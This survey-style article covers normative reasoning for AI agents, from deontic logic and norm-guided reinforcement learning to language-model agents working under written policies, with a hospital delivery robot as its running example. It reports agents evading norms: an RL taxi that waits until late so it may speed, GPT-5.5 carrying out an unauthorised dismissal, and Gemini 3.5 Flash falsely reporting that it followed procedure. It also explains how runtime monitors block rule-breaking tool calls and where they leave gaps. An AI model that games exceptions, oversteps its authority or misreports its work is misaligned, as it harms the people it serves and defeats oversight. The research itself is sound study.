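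*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) tests contrary-to-duty obligations in a similar framework. In its example, an agent ought to keep a medicine cabinet full, and if the cabinet isn't full, it ought to make sure an order is placed next. The test forces the agent to violate the first obligation, then checks whether the second holds in the resulting state. This works if the second duty begins after the violation, but a robot that should enter quietly must comply with N3 in the same step that violates N1.

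### The Pinocchio pipeline

In all these systems, someone has to write the norms and their exceptions. Alcaraz's thesis proposes a pipeline that also helps to obtain them:

1. The designer chooses an existing method to identify norms from data.
2. An algorithm called ARIA learns the exceptions from records of behaviour and represents them as a graph of arguments that attack one another.
3. During training, "avatars" that model the stakeholders contribute the arguments that apply in the current state. A norm applies if its own argument survives the attacks.
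4. The agent receives −1 for each applicable norm it breaks. It learns separate estimates for reward and violations and combines them lexicographically.

In the thesis's main example, a self-driving taxi must not stop on the road. The taxi company's avatar argues that taxis may stop there to pick up customers. The law enforcement avatar replies that there is a free parking space nearby. This defeats the exception, so a taxi that stops on the road violates the norm. The designer can remove the avatars after training to keep the stakeholders' reasoning private, and investigators can reconnect them after an accident.

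Alcaraz trained such a taxi for two million steps on a 10 × 10 grid, with norms against driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. It committed no violations and earned 77 of the 79 points possible without one. Alcaraz wrote the norms and arguments for these tests by hand. He evaluated ARIA separately, on standard classification datasets, so no experiment in the thesis covers the whole process from raw data to a compliant agent.

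### Agents that evade norms

In a second version of the taxi test, the taxi was not penalized for waiting before it picked up its passenger. It again earned the maximum of 140.5 points without a violation, but it did so by waiting until evening, when a taxi with a passenger counted as late and was allowed to speed. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance, which means that an agent deliberately brings about an exception so that it no longer has to comply. If a hospital allowed late deliveries to cross the ward, its robot could similarly learn to wait in the pharmacy until its delivery was late.

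An agent can use an exception without evading the norm. Alcaraz excuses an agent if something else caused the exception and the agent has no compliant way to reach its goal. He also accepts exceptions that the agent has to trigger while pursuing another legitimate goal by compliant means. For example, a household energy system may become entitled to buy extra power because it has shared its own with the neighbours.

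To remedy this, he has the agent learn how likely each action is to trigger an exception. The agent is responsible for an exception if it chooses an action that makes the exception more likely than an available alternative would. Any later failure to comply with the norm then counts against the agent, although the failure isn't formally a violation. In the simplest version, the agent first minimises violations, then these failures, and only then maximises reward. Two refined versions also take the agent's goals into account, and the second makes the allowance for other legitimate goals.

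Alcaraz compared the methods on six small decision processes with no randomness. A policy that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one of them, the simplest method in four, and the refined versions in five and six. The methods can therefore separate the cases that Alcaraz's definition distinguishes. But the policy used for comparison ignores norms altogether, so the results don't measure how often an ordinary norm-guided agent would evade them.

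### What the agent can perceive

Another of Neufeld's Pac-Man experiments shows that the description of the state can determine whether an agent acts on a permission. In the large maze, Neufeld permitted the agents to eat the blue ghost but not the orange one. The supervised agent ate 0.831 blue ghosts per game and no orange ones. The norm-guided agent without a supervisor kept avoiding both, because its description of the state included the number of nearby ghosts but not their colour. After Neufeld added the colours, this agent ate 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ones per game.

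Neufeld could fix this by hand because the game program records the colour and position of every ghost. In their 2026 paper, Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that having such labels is a strong assumption in many real-world problems, and suggest obtaining them with other techniques, such as detecting objects in images. For N1, the robot needs only a map that shows the ward. A rule against entering while patients are asleep also requires a way to detect sleep. If the detector misses a sleeping patient, the prover derives no prohibition, so the supervisor lets the robot in, a robot in training receives no penalty, and the log records the crossing as compliant.

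## Language models as agents under norms

In the systems described so far, someone has to translate the norms into a formal language before the agent can use them. Many agents in use in 2026 are language models, which take both the goal and the norms in natural language. A hospital could give such an agent the delivery order, the robot handbook and tools for steering the robot. The agent would have to work out what the handbook requires in this case, and then do it. A model can fail at either step, and researchers mostly test the two separately.

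### Inferences about obligation and permission

In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) tested the first step in its simplest form. They gave five models a premise such as "You are not permitted to litter" and asked whether a second sentence followed from it. Their 640 problems cover eleven patterns of inference, eight of which also have an epistemic version, about what is certain or possible.

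With instructions alone, GPT-4o answered 84 per cent of the deontic problems correctly and 94 per cent of the epistemic ones. It did worse when the sentences contradicted common sense, as in "It is not obligatory to care for your children". Two of its errors concern very basic relations:

- It accepted the step from "obligatory" to "permitted" only 57 per cent of the time, although it always accepted the equivalent step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". The test is partly to blame. It sometimes expresses permission as "you can choose to", and GPT-4o sensibly denied that "You must take care of your health" implies "You can choose to take care of your health".
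- It accepted the step from "not permitted to do A" to "obligatory not to do A" 72 per cent of the time. When asked to reason step by step first, it accepted the same step only 32 per cent of the time.

Standard deontic logic accepts the inference "You must mail the letter, so you must mail it or burn it", which is known as Ross's paradox. The test follows intuition instead and marks it invalid. GPT-4o rejected such inferences in 40 per cent of cases and Llama-3.3-70B in 10 per cent, so both models' answers mostly matched the logic. Given one solved example of each pattern, both rejected them every time, but the example for this pattern was the letter inference itself, so the models may have copied its form. The results on free-choice permission are hard to use because the detailed table in the paper contradicts both the text and one of the examples.

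When the condition of one rule was false, the models also tended to infer that there was no duty. But if first-year students must submit assignments and Mia is not a first-year student, another rule may still require her to submit them. An agent that read N2 this way would overlook N3 on entering the ward and conclude that it could set its chime as it liked.

All five models date from 2024. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes newer models and uses Wason's selection task, in which the solver chooses which cards to turn over to check whether anyone has broken a rule. In one example, a guard is obliged to unlock the door if it is sunny, and the correct cards are "sunny" and "guard leaving". The models gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B chose both. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B chose "sunny" and "guard unlocking the door", so they would have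 missed a guard who left. One example doesn't establish an error rate, but a compliance monitor that made the same mistake would inspect robots that had done what the rule required instead of robots that hadn't.

### Applying long rules to a case

Real rules are much longer than one sentence. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks drawn from American tax, housing and immigration law and from airline baggage policies. Each task supplies the rules and the facts. On 35 hard tax calculations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best among the models that answered directly, getting 41 per cent correct.

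Two months later, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *DAR*, put the statute in a file and let models search it and run calculations. With one set of tools, GPT-5.2 rose from 30 to 60 per cent on the tax calculations and Qwen3.5-397B from 53 to 77 per cent, while the smaller Qwen3.5-35B fell from 34 to 11 per cent. Qwen3.5-397B is an open model and its 77 per cent is the paper's highest score on this task, although the paper concludes that such tools help proprietary models and hurt open ones. About a quarter of the open models' runs with these tools exceeded a ten-minute limit, so slowness explains part of the loss. Developers have released stronger models since both studies.

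### Completing a task under a written policy

An agent that acts can do harm as well as give a wrong answer, so a single score isn't enough to evaluate it. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports task completion and compliance separately. In one test, agents handle 50 airline requests by calling tools, under rules such as "check that the passenger hasn't flown any part of the trip before cancelling it". The table shows the results when the agents had the policy in plain words and nothing enforced it.

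| Model | Completed the task | Broke no rule | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48% | 64% | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 58% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 82% | 52% |

Nearly half of Claude Haiku 4.5's completed tasks involved a violation. It completed more tasks than GPT-5.4-mini, but fewer without breaking a rule.

Compliance rates alone can also mislead, because an agent that gets little done, like the Pac-Man player that never left its starting position, has few chances to break a rule. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) has 165 tasks in business software with at least one forbidden action or protected record. Of the sixteen models or configurations tested, Nemotron Super 3 120B respected these limits most often, in 95.2 per cent of the tasks, but ranked fourteenth overall.

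Longer policies are harder for agents to follow. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in simulated companies with email, calendars and a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. An agent passes a task only if it meets all of that task's criteria. Across the 65 tasks, 232 of the 824 criteria check that the agent did nothing forbidden. In July 2026 Claude Fable 5 passed 36.2 per cent of its trials at its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 23.5 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 21.9 per cent. Allowing one failed criterion raises Opus 4.8's pass rate to about 46 per cent, but the missed criterion was often an approval or a hold, the kind of step a hospital would least want its robot to skip. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since July, so these scores probably understate what the best agents can now do.

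*MANTRA* (2026) used a solver to validate its 285 compliance tasks. None of the six models it tested reached very high compliance with the required procedures.

### Stating the rule and acting against it

In some of the handbook tasks, a request conflicts with the policy, and the right response is to stop. In one task, only two named people may authorise an involuntary dismissal, but a vice-president who is neither of them emails an order to dismiss someone immediately. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every trial that Panavas and colleagues examined. In one trial, at its highest reasoning setting, it searched for written authorisation from the two people, noted that there was none, and still carried out the dismissal.

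This model had found the rule and the relevant fact, so up to that point it would have earned full marks on a test of deontic inference. In another trial, Claude Opus 4.8 had to check that a manager had approved an expense of $7,500. It looked up the account that had posted the approval and found that it belonged to the junior analyst who had incurred the expense. It then reasoned its way to the false conclusion that the account was the finance controller's, and cleared the expense.

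A third agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash, submitted an insurance request based on a laboratory result that had expired the day before. It never opened the result but reported that it had strictly followed the procedure. Nearly every failed run ended with a confident report of this kind, so a hospital should not treat the robot's account as evidence of compliance.

Panavas and colleagues think that a handbook works for current models as one more source whose influence fades over a long task, rather than as a standing authority. The cases fit this explanation, but they come from reading failed runs, without a count of how often each kind of failure occurs. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) offers some support from a different benchmark, where, under pressure, strong task success often came with a sharp fall in compliance and appeals to authority triggered violations most reliably.

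An agent that refuses every request departing from the handbook fails the tasks in which the handbook's author has legitimately changed a rule by email. Similarly, if a nurse tells the robot to go through the ward, the robot has to find out whether she may waive N1.

### Translating written norms into formal rules

One remedy is to let the model translate the norms and leave their application to a solver. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, did the translation for part of an Australian telecommunications code:

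1. A model splits the code into short passages.
2. For each passage, a model receives instructions and a few solved examples. It names the basic propositions, builds if-then rules from them and marks each conclusion as obligatory, forbidden or permitted.
3. The researchers compare the rules with a version written by experts.

A theorem prover like the one in Neufeld's normative supervisor could then apply the rules. Take a clause under which a supplier may close a complaint only if the customer consents or the supplier has complied with certain other clauses. A correct translation includes these two rules, the second of which is an exception to the first:

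- complaint(X) ⇒ [O] ¬closeComplaint(X)
- complaint(X), consentConsumer(X) ⇒ [P] closeComplaint(X)

One of the translations had four permissions like the second rule but left out the first rule. Each permission was reasonable, but together they prohibited nothing, so a prover would never have reported a violation.

The best run overall came from a version of GPT-4o with extra training on other parts of the code. It produced 45 rules, of which 36 fully matched one of the experts' 52, so 20 per cent of its rules had no full match and 31 per cent of the experts' rules were missing. Some of the models' extra rules had a basis in the text, so not every mismatch is a mistake. Horner and colleagues also cite an experiment in which three experienced coders independently formalised the same copyright provisions. They agreed on about 3 per cent of the rules, and on 26 to 53 per cent after settling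 on a common vocabulary.

All the models in the study labelled obligations and permissions correctly, but smaller models can confuse the two. In *PolicyKG* (2026), Mistral 7B Instruct classified 443 institutional rules with 87 per cent accuracy, but mistook 22 of the 75 permissions for obligations, an error that could lead a robot to treat permission to use the lift as a requirement to use it.

*DeonticBench* shows how such errors affect the final answer. The models it tests can write the rules and facts as a program in the logic programming language Prolog, and a solver then runs the program. On questions about baggage fees, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6 per cent when it answered directly and 86 per cent when it wrote programs after seeing solved examples. Without the examples, its programs also scored 6 per cent, so the formal language alone did not help. On yes-or-no tax questions, writing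 programs lowered its score from 70 to 29 per cent, even with examples.

Dou and colleagues also examined hard cases in which GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed at every attempt. In housing law, more than 90 per cent of the errors came from using the wrong rule. In the tax calculations, the most common error was encoding the wrong facts, such as a taxpayer's filing status. The solver cannot correct such errors because it computes only what follows from the program it is given.

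Formal proof doesn't close this gap either. In *interwhen* (2026), a model writes a checker for each rule and proves in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that the checker meets its specification. But the model also writes the specification from the policy, and the proof doesn't show that the two match.

### Verifying the plan and blocking the call

Soteria, the system that He and colleagues built, puts a person at this step. It works as follows:

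1. A language model drafts formal rules from the policy and the descriptions of the tools. A person goes through the policy clause by clause, corrects the draft and adds what is missing. The airline policy took a few hours and yielded 24 formulas.
2. For each task, the model writes a plan that can branch depending on what the tools return.
3. A program verifier checks that every tool call is valid, that the plan can't get stuck and that every possible run obeys the rules. If a check fails, the model revises the plan, up to eight times.
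4. The agent carries out the plan. Before each call, a monitor tests whether the call would break a rule given everything the agent has done so far, and blocks it if so.
5. After a block, the agent looks in the plan for another way forward.

The rule about cancelling a trip becomes:

∀c : Cancel. ∃c′ : NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ id(c′) = id(c) ∧ result(c′) = true

It requires that before (≺) every cancellation c, a check c′ of the same reservation found that no flight had been flown. A plan that looks up the booking date and then cancels fails at step 3, before the agent has changed anything. Neufeld's supervisor could not look ahead in this way.

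With Soteria, all four models complied in every task. The share of airline tasks they completed without a violation rose to 60 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini, 62 for Gemini 3 Flash, 70 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 88 for Claude Opus 4.6. The monitor accounted for most of the compliance. With planning and verification but no monitor, GPT-5.4-mini still committed 12 violations in the 50 tasks.

The perfect compliance score should be read with caution, because it counts only violations of the formal rules that the monitor enforces. If the person at step 1 misreads a clause, the agent can break the actual policy and still score 100 per cent. While auditing their results, He and colleagues corrected some wrong rules and added missing ones. They don't report how many errors the model's drafts contained, but judging by Horner's figures, a reviewer should probably expect many.

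They also conclude that safety and usefulness "need not be traded off". This holds for the airline tasks but not for 43 longer tasks with files and documents, of which Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30 per cent without enforcement and 19 per cent with Soteria. Without enforcement, it completed only 12 per cent without violations, so Soteria still did better by this stricter measure. But the agent had completed some tasks only by breaking rules, and a hospital would notice that this work was no longer getting done.

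The monitor can enforce N2 and N3 by blocking each route until the robot has set its chime correctly but, like any filter, it can't enforce a duty to report an entry afterwards. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) attaches such duties to permissions. For example, an agent may install software only if it accepts a duty to notify the head of security. The policy languages Rego and Cedar have no construct for this. In the proposed design, the agent receives the duty along with the result of the installation, and still has to fulfil it. Soteria checks that the plan contains any required follow-up, and looks for unfulfilled duties when the task ends.

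The monitor also needs facts that don't come from the model. A rule that a manager must approve large expenses would have stopped Claude Opus 4.8 if the monitor had looked up the account's owner in the staff records, but not if the monitor had relied on the model to identify the owner.

### Norms as constraints and values as objectives

Soteria divides the work between rules that limit the agent and a model that pursues the task within those limits. Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, propose a general architecture along these lines. Norms determine an acceptable region AR, a set of pairs of states and actions. Values determine a function v that scores actions. In state s, the agent chooses

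a*(s) = argmax v(s, a), subject to (s, a) ∈ AR

If the norms leave no acceptable action, they conflict, and a further function selects which norm to override based on the values. In the robot's case, the region still contains the detour with the chime on, so there is no conflict to resolve and N1 works as a strict filter. Sileno and Zurek recognise that constraints can exclude valuable actions, and treat assessing the norms as a separate, continuing task. For the robot, that means someone has to revise N1 or add an exception.

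The region also needs a careful definition. One of their suggestions is to accept everything that isn't forbidden. An obligation to report an entry would then exclude nothing, unless the designer also forbade every alternative to reporting.

Sileno and Zurek distinguish following a norm from endorsing it. An agent follows a group's norms to the extent that its own constraints fit them, and endorses a norm to the extent that what the norm requires is good enough by the agent's own values. GPT-5.5 did not follow the rule on dismissals, although it could find and apply it. An agent that Soteria's monitor stops from breaking the rules may neither follow nor endorse them. If so, its compliance ends where the formal rules have a gap. If the hospital forgot to formalise N3, such a robot might well cross the ward with its chime on. Sileno and Zurek present their architecture as a conceptual sketch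 without experiments, and it includes no test of whether a language model endorses a norm or has merely been stopped from breaking it.

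## Norm-guided choice among several agents

If a monitor blocks forbidden actions, an agent cannot choose whether to comply. But when robots from different manufacturers share a building, there may be nobody who can install such a monitor in all of them. Each robot then has to decide for itself, taking into account what the others will decide. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) gives the usual model of this situation. A normative multi-agent system is a group of agents together with one or more normative systems. The agents can decide whether to follow the explicit norms, and the normative systems specify how and how far the agents can change those norms.

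### Norms that agents can break

Suppose the hospital fits the ward door with a lock that no robot can open. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013), in *Regulated MAS*, call this regimentation, and contrast it with regulation, under which agents can violate a constraint but choose not to. They argue that a constraint nobody can violate is more like a physical law than a norm. A bank can regiment the rule that no account is overdrawn, because its own software moves the money, but it can only regulate whether customers write cheques for more than they have.

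The lock would guarantee compliance with N1, but it would also keep out a robot that had to enter during a fire. Boella and colleagues add that treating norms as constraints doesn't specify what should happen after a violation, and that it is unclear how a constraint could represent a permission, such as permission to use a resource. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre (2009), in *Ruling the Blocks World*, describe a compromise in which the system judges an action by its result and undoes it if the result is unacceptable, as a database does when two updates conflict. This is little help in a ward, where some actions, such as waking a patient, can't be undone.

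The second half of the definition, about changing norms, is harder to formalise than it looks. Suppose the hospital wants to excuse robots with a broken chime from N2. Pigozzi and van der Torre show that there can be two ways to add such an exception. The hospital can restrict N2 to robots with a working chime, or it can restrict N1 in the same way, so that a robot with a broken chime has no duty to stay out from which the duty to sound the chime could be derived. Both changes remove the unwanted obligation, but the second also lets every robot with a broken chime into the ward.

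The time at which a change takes effect also matters. If the hospital repeals N1 at noon, a robot that entered at 11:55 has still committed a violation. Lawyers call a repeal that leaves past effects in place abrogation. Annulment would cancel the past effects as well, so the robot's entry would no longer count as a violation.

### When one robot's duty depends on another's

Call the medicine robot A, and suppose it has set out on the detour. A second robot, B, is bringing linen the other way, and the detour corridor is too narrow for both. The hospital has four norms for this:

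- M1: B must stay out of the ward.
- M2: if B stays out of the ward, A must wait in a bay, because B will need the corridor.
- M3: if B stays out and A waits, A must switch on its signal light.
- M4: if B enters the ward, A must alert a nurse.

Under ordinary deontic detachment, M1 and M2 together imply that A must wait. But if B breaks M1 and cuts through the ward, A will wait for a robot that never comes, and the medicine will arrive even later.

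David Makinson raised the problem with an example about a debt. John owes Peter $1,000, and if John pays, Peter must give him a receipt. It doesn't follow that Peter must write a receipt now. Makinson traced the difficulty partly to time and partly to the fact that the two duties fall on different people. Pigozzi and van der Torre take from this the principle that agents may assume their own compliance but not anyone else's. They build it into a procedure that assigns each proposition to at most one agent, who controls it, and requires the content of each norm to be under a single agent's control. Given a set of facts F, an agent's obligations are computed as follows:

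1. Keep the norms whose content this agent controls, except any whose content is already ruled out by F and the norm's own condition.
2. Start with an empty set E. Add the content of each remaining norm whose condition follows from F and E together, provided the result is consistent with F.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes. The agent's obligations are whatever follows from E.

Only the agent's own obligations enter E, so what another agent does counts only once it is a fact.

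| Facts | B's obligations | A's obligations |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stay out | None |
| B is staying out | Stay out | Wait, with the signal light on |
| B has entered | None | Alert a nurse |

In the second row, A combines a fact about B with one of its own obligations to derive the duty to use its light, which seems right. In the third row, step 1 discards M1 because B has already broken it, which is another instance of the drowning problem.

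The first row causes more trouble in practice. Peter can put off the receipt until he has the money, but A may have to choose between waiting and driving on before it can see what B does. Having no obligation yet doesn't help it choose. An aggregative system, which derives only combined obligations, would add a single obligation that B stay out and A wait. This describes how the two robots should ideally behave, but A can't bring it about alone.

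A could instead estimate the probability that B complies. If waiting delays A by three minutes and meeting B head-on delays it by ten, A should wait whenever that probability is above 30 per cent. The probability depends on what B stands to gain by breaking M1, which is a question for game theory.

### Sanctions in a two-robot game

In a simpler case, both robots have deliveries for which the ward is a short cut, and N1 applies to both. Each robot cares only about its own delivery, like the selfish agents in the BOID architecture. A delivery is worth 4. Entering the ward saves a robot time worth 3, but each intrusion keeps the nurses busy, which lowers both robots' payoffs by 2. The table lists A's payoff first.

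| No sanction | B stays out | B enters |
|---|---|---|
| A stays out | 4, 4 | 2, 5 |
| A enters | 5, 2 | 3, 3 |

Whatever B does, A gains 1 by entering, and the same is true of B. Both therefore enter and get 3 each, although each would have got 4 if both had obeyed the rule. "Both enter" is the only Nash equilibrium, which is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone.

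Now suppose the hospital detects every intrusion and deducts 2 from the intruder's payoff.

| Sanction of 2 | B stays out | B enters |
|---|---|---|
| A stays out | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| A enters | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

Staying out is now better for each robot whatever the other does, so compliance is the only equilibrium. More generally, if the sanction is s and the probability of detection is p, entering changes a robot's expected payoff by 1 − ps. Compliance by both is an equilibrium when ps is at least 1, and the only one when ps is greater than 1. With a sanction of 2, the hospital must detect more than half of all intrusions to be sure of compliance.

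This calculation assumes that the chance of detection doesn't depend on what the other robot does. Suppose instead that a nurse always catches a lone intruder but catches only one of two, with equal probability, and that the sanction is 1.6. A robot that enters alone gets 3.4, less than the 4 it would get by staying out. If both enter, each expects 2.2, more than the 2 it would get by leaving the ward to the other. There are two equilibria, one in which both comply and one in which neither does, and each robot does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Horty's two drivers also face two equilibria, but they need to choose different actions from each other. A sanction above 2 would remove the equilibrium in which neither robot complies.

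Rewards can work in the same way. Rewarding each robot with 2 for staying out changes the comparison as much as deducting 2 for entering, but the hospital then has to give the reward whenever a robot stays out. In either case, the hospital has to know roughly how much entering is worth to the robots. *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* addresses this problem with six strategies for adjusting sanctions while a system is running, based on agents' preferences and how well the norms are working, and tests them in a traffic simulator.

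### Who enforces the enforcers?

A sanction also needs someone to impose it. In *Normative Multiagent Systems and Trust Dynamics*, Boella and van der Torre (2005) model an agent that attributes goals and desires to the normative system. The agent can then predict how the system will respond, and may break a norm because it believes no sanction will follow.

Grossi and colleagues make the enforcer a player in the game. An agent chooses whether to comply, and the enforcer then chooses whether to fulfil its own duty to punish violations and reward compliance. The agent's payoff comes first.

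| | Enforcer does its duty | Enforcer doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Agent complies | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent violates | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both agents do as they should. This assumes that the enforcer gets a payoff of 1 for doing its duty and 0 otherwise. If a busy nurse would rather not write reports, her payoffs are reversed, and a robot that knows this will enter. The hospital could add a norm that nurses must report intrusions, but someone would then have to enforce that norm too.

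Grossi and colleagues conclude that implementing norms tends to require more norms, without end, unless at some level every remaining norm is regimented or enforced automatically. In the hospital, a door sensor that logs every entry could end the regress. They also mention an earlier proposal by Boella and van der Torre to have enforcers check one another, which works only if the enforcers don't collude.

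### A reason or a price

Grossi and colleagues expressly leave out the power of norms to motivate, so their agents respond only to payoffs. Boella and colleagues report the sociologist Göran Therborn's distinction between acting to achieve an end and acting normatively, out of a wish to do the right thing. A similar question about motive arose for a single robot in weighted planning. With several agents, each agent's motive also affects what the others can expect of it.

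The two kinds of agent can behave alike when enforcement is perfect. If the probability of detection falls to 40 per cent, a robot that responds only to the sanction of 2 enters, while one that subtracts 2 because intrusions are wrong stays out. The second robot still weighs the norm against the benefits of entering. A robot that takes N1 as a conclusive reason would exclude the short cut from its calculations.

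In van der Torre's "violation games", conversely, obligation itself depends on expected reactions. In Pigozzi and van der Torre's example, a boy ought to eat his vegetables if he expects that not eating them will lead to a violation, which his parents signal by withholding dessert. They may relent on his birthday, so the violation doesn't follow automatically from the norm. If they relent most of the time, the norm is no longer in force.

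This is a plausible account of when a rule is in force in a group, but a less plausible account of what an agent ought to do, because it implies that a robot that could rely on lenient nurses would have no obligation to let patients sleep. A hospital's choice between the two views depends partly on who built the robot. The hospital can make its own robots treat N1 as a reason, but it can't check whether a courier company's robot does the same. That robot may be badly designed or even malicious, so the hospital needs sanctions or a lock.

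### What counts as permission to enter

Unlike sanctions, which change the value of an option, constitutive norms can change what an action is institutionally. They have the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, handing over an object may count as a sale, but Noriega and colleagues note that the seller must own the object, not merely possess it.

Pigozzi and van der Torre describe a way to connect such norms to obligations in input/output logic. The system first applies the counts-as rules to the facts to derive institutional facts, then applies the regulative norms to both sets of facts. Suppose the hospital adopts a rule that the charge nurse's consent counts as a waiver, and restricts N1 to cases without a waiver. If the charge nurse consents, the system derives a waiver and no obligation to stay out. N1 still applies if only a visitor consents, because the system then derives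 no waiver. The waiver does not affect N3, so the robot must still turn off its chime when it enters.

The robot now has a fifth option. At 11:50 it can spend a minute calling the charge nurse and, if she agrees, cross the ward quietly and deliver at 11:59 without violating any norm. Because the call changes nothing about the building, a planner can find this option only if its list of actions includes the call and its model includes the call's institutional effect.

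Instead of changing a rule, an institution can also change a definition. Pigozzi and van der Torre cite a court case about whether a ban on dogs in certain premises applied to a blind person's guide dog. A judge cannot rewrite the ban but can hold that a guide dog doesn't count as a "dog" within its meaning. Grossi and colleagues use the same method to extend enforcement. If the hospital declares that the lobby outside the ward counts as part of the ward, N1 and its sanctions apply there immediately. Logicians still disagree about the basic properties of "counts as", including whether X must count as Z if X counts as Y and Y counts as Z.

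### Rights and the plans they make possible

The charge nurse's consent works because she has a power, one of four kinds of right that the jurist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished. Each kind gives another party a corresponding position.

| Right | The other party's position | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Duty | B may have a claim that A wait, so A has a duty to wait |
| Privilege | No claim | A may use the detour, and B has no claim that it keep off |
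| Power | Liability | The charge nurse can release A from N1 |
| Immunity | Disability | A porter can't release A from N1, so the patients keep its protection |

Dong, Doder and colleagues (2023), in *Rights and Practical Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, study the role of such rights in planning. In their example, Avery suspects he has an illness that would entitle him to retire early. He plans to take a test and ask for the result. His right to know is a power, because his request will create a duty for the doctor to inform him. Avery has no corresponding claim until he asks.

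Their logic records beliefs and intended actions with times attached. As in Meyer's dynamic logic, an action is obligatory if not doing it leads to a violation, here written v and dated to the next moment:

O(a)ₜ = □ₜ(¬do(a)ₜ → vₜ₊₁)

The logic also separates two kinds of belief. Avery's strong beliefs don't depend on his plans, while his weak beliefs also include what follows if he carries out his intentions. When he only intends to ask, the doctor's duty to inform him follows only from his weak beliefs, but this lets him base a plan on a duty that doesn't exist yet. Once he has asked, the duty follows from his strong beliefs.

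But Avery can't be sure that the doctor will fulfil it. Dong and colleagues give two tests for adding an intention to the database. A set of intentions is coherent if it can be carried out, and optimal if it also avoids violations. The doctor's intention to ignore Avery is coherent but not optimal. They recommend optimality for keeping an artificial agent's plans legal, and coherence for reasoning about violations that occur. If the doctor ignores him, Avery can plan to complain to the hospital director, which may lead the doctor to change her mind.

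A hospital robot would presumably need both tests, optimality for its own intentions and coherence for its predictions about others. This is awkward in the system because everyone's intentions are stored in one shared database. The system also allows only one intention at each time, so Avery can't plan to apply for retirement if he is informed and complain if he isn't. Only one action can occur at a time, so an obligatory action makes every other action forbidden at that moment. The doctor couldn't answer an emergency call when she was due to inform Avery, and A and B couldn't act at the same time.

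### What remains unsettled

Pigozzi and van der Torre describe combining norms and detachment with game theory as perhaps the most fundamental challenge for deontic logic. STIT logic derives obligations from agents' choices and the value of the outcomes but has no explicit norms, while input/output logic has explicit norms but no payoffs. A combined theory would have to derive the robots' duties from M1 to M4 and predict whether B has reason to comply.

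The logic in *From Actions to Obligations* can evaluate an agent's actions without predicting what another agent will choose. In its drug example, Bethany knows that the first drug is worth 0 to the allergic patient and the second 40, but Alice chooses which to give. Both drugs remain possible whether Bethany tells Alice about the allergy or keeps quiet, so each of Bethany's actions has an expected value of 20. Without a further condition, the logic makes both speaking and keeping quiet obligatory. It favours speaking only under a condition that requires Alice to know of the allergy. A game theorist would reason backwards from Alice's choice. Alice will give the second drug if she knows of the allergy and the first if she doesn't, so speaking is worth 40 and silence 0. The paper leaves the link to game theory for future work.

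It also leaves out simultaneous actions, as do Grossi and colleagues, so neither covers the two robots' game as it stands. Another difficulty is that hospitals seldom assign numerical payoffs to their rules. In *Normative System Games*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2007) study the game-theoretic properties of normative systems in which agents rank several goals by priority. Such rankings may be easier to obtain than payoffs.

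Some duties don't belong to anyone in particular. A lone bystander will probably rescue a drowning child, but if there are a hundred bystanders, nobody may do it. Van der Torre suggests that each bystander should ask which norm they would accept for such cases, and then act on it. It seems that everyone should jump in, unless there is a recognised way to pick out a few, such as the good swimmers. If a patient falls near ten robots, the hospital wants one of them to fetch a nurse, but Pigozzi and van der Torre's procedure can't use a norm that doesn't specify which robot must act. The hospital could assign the duty to the nearest robot, and to the next nearest if the first fails. But the second robot would have no duty until it knew that the first had failed, and the patient might have been on the floor for several minutes by then.
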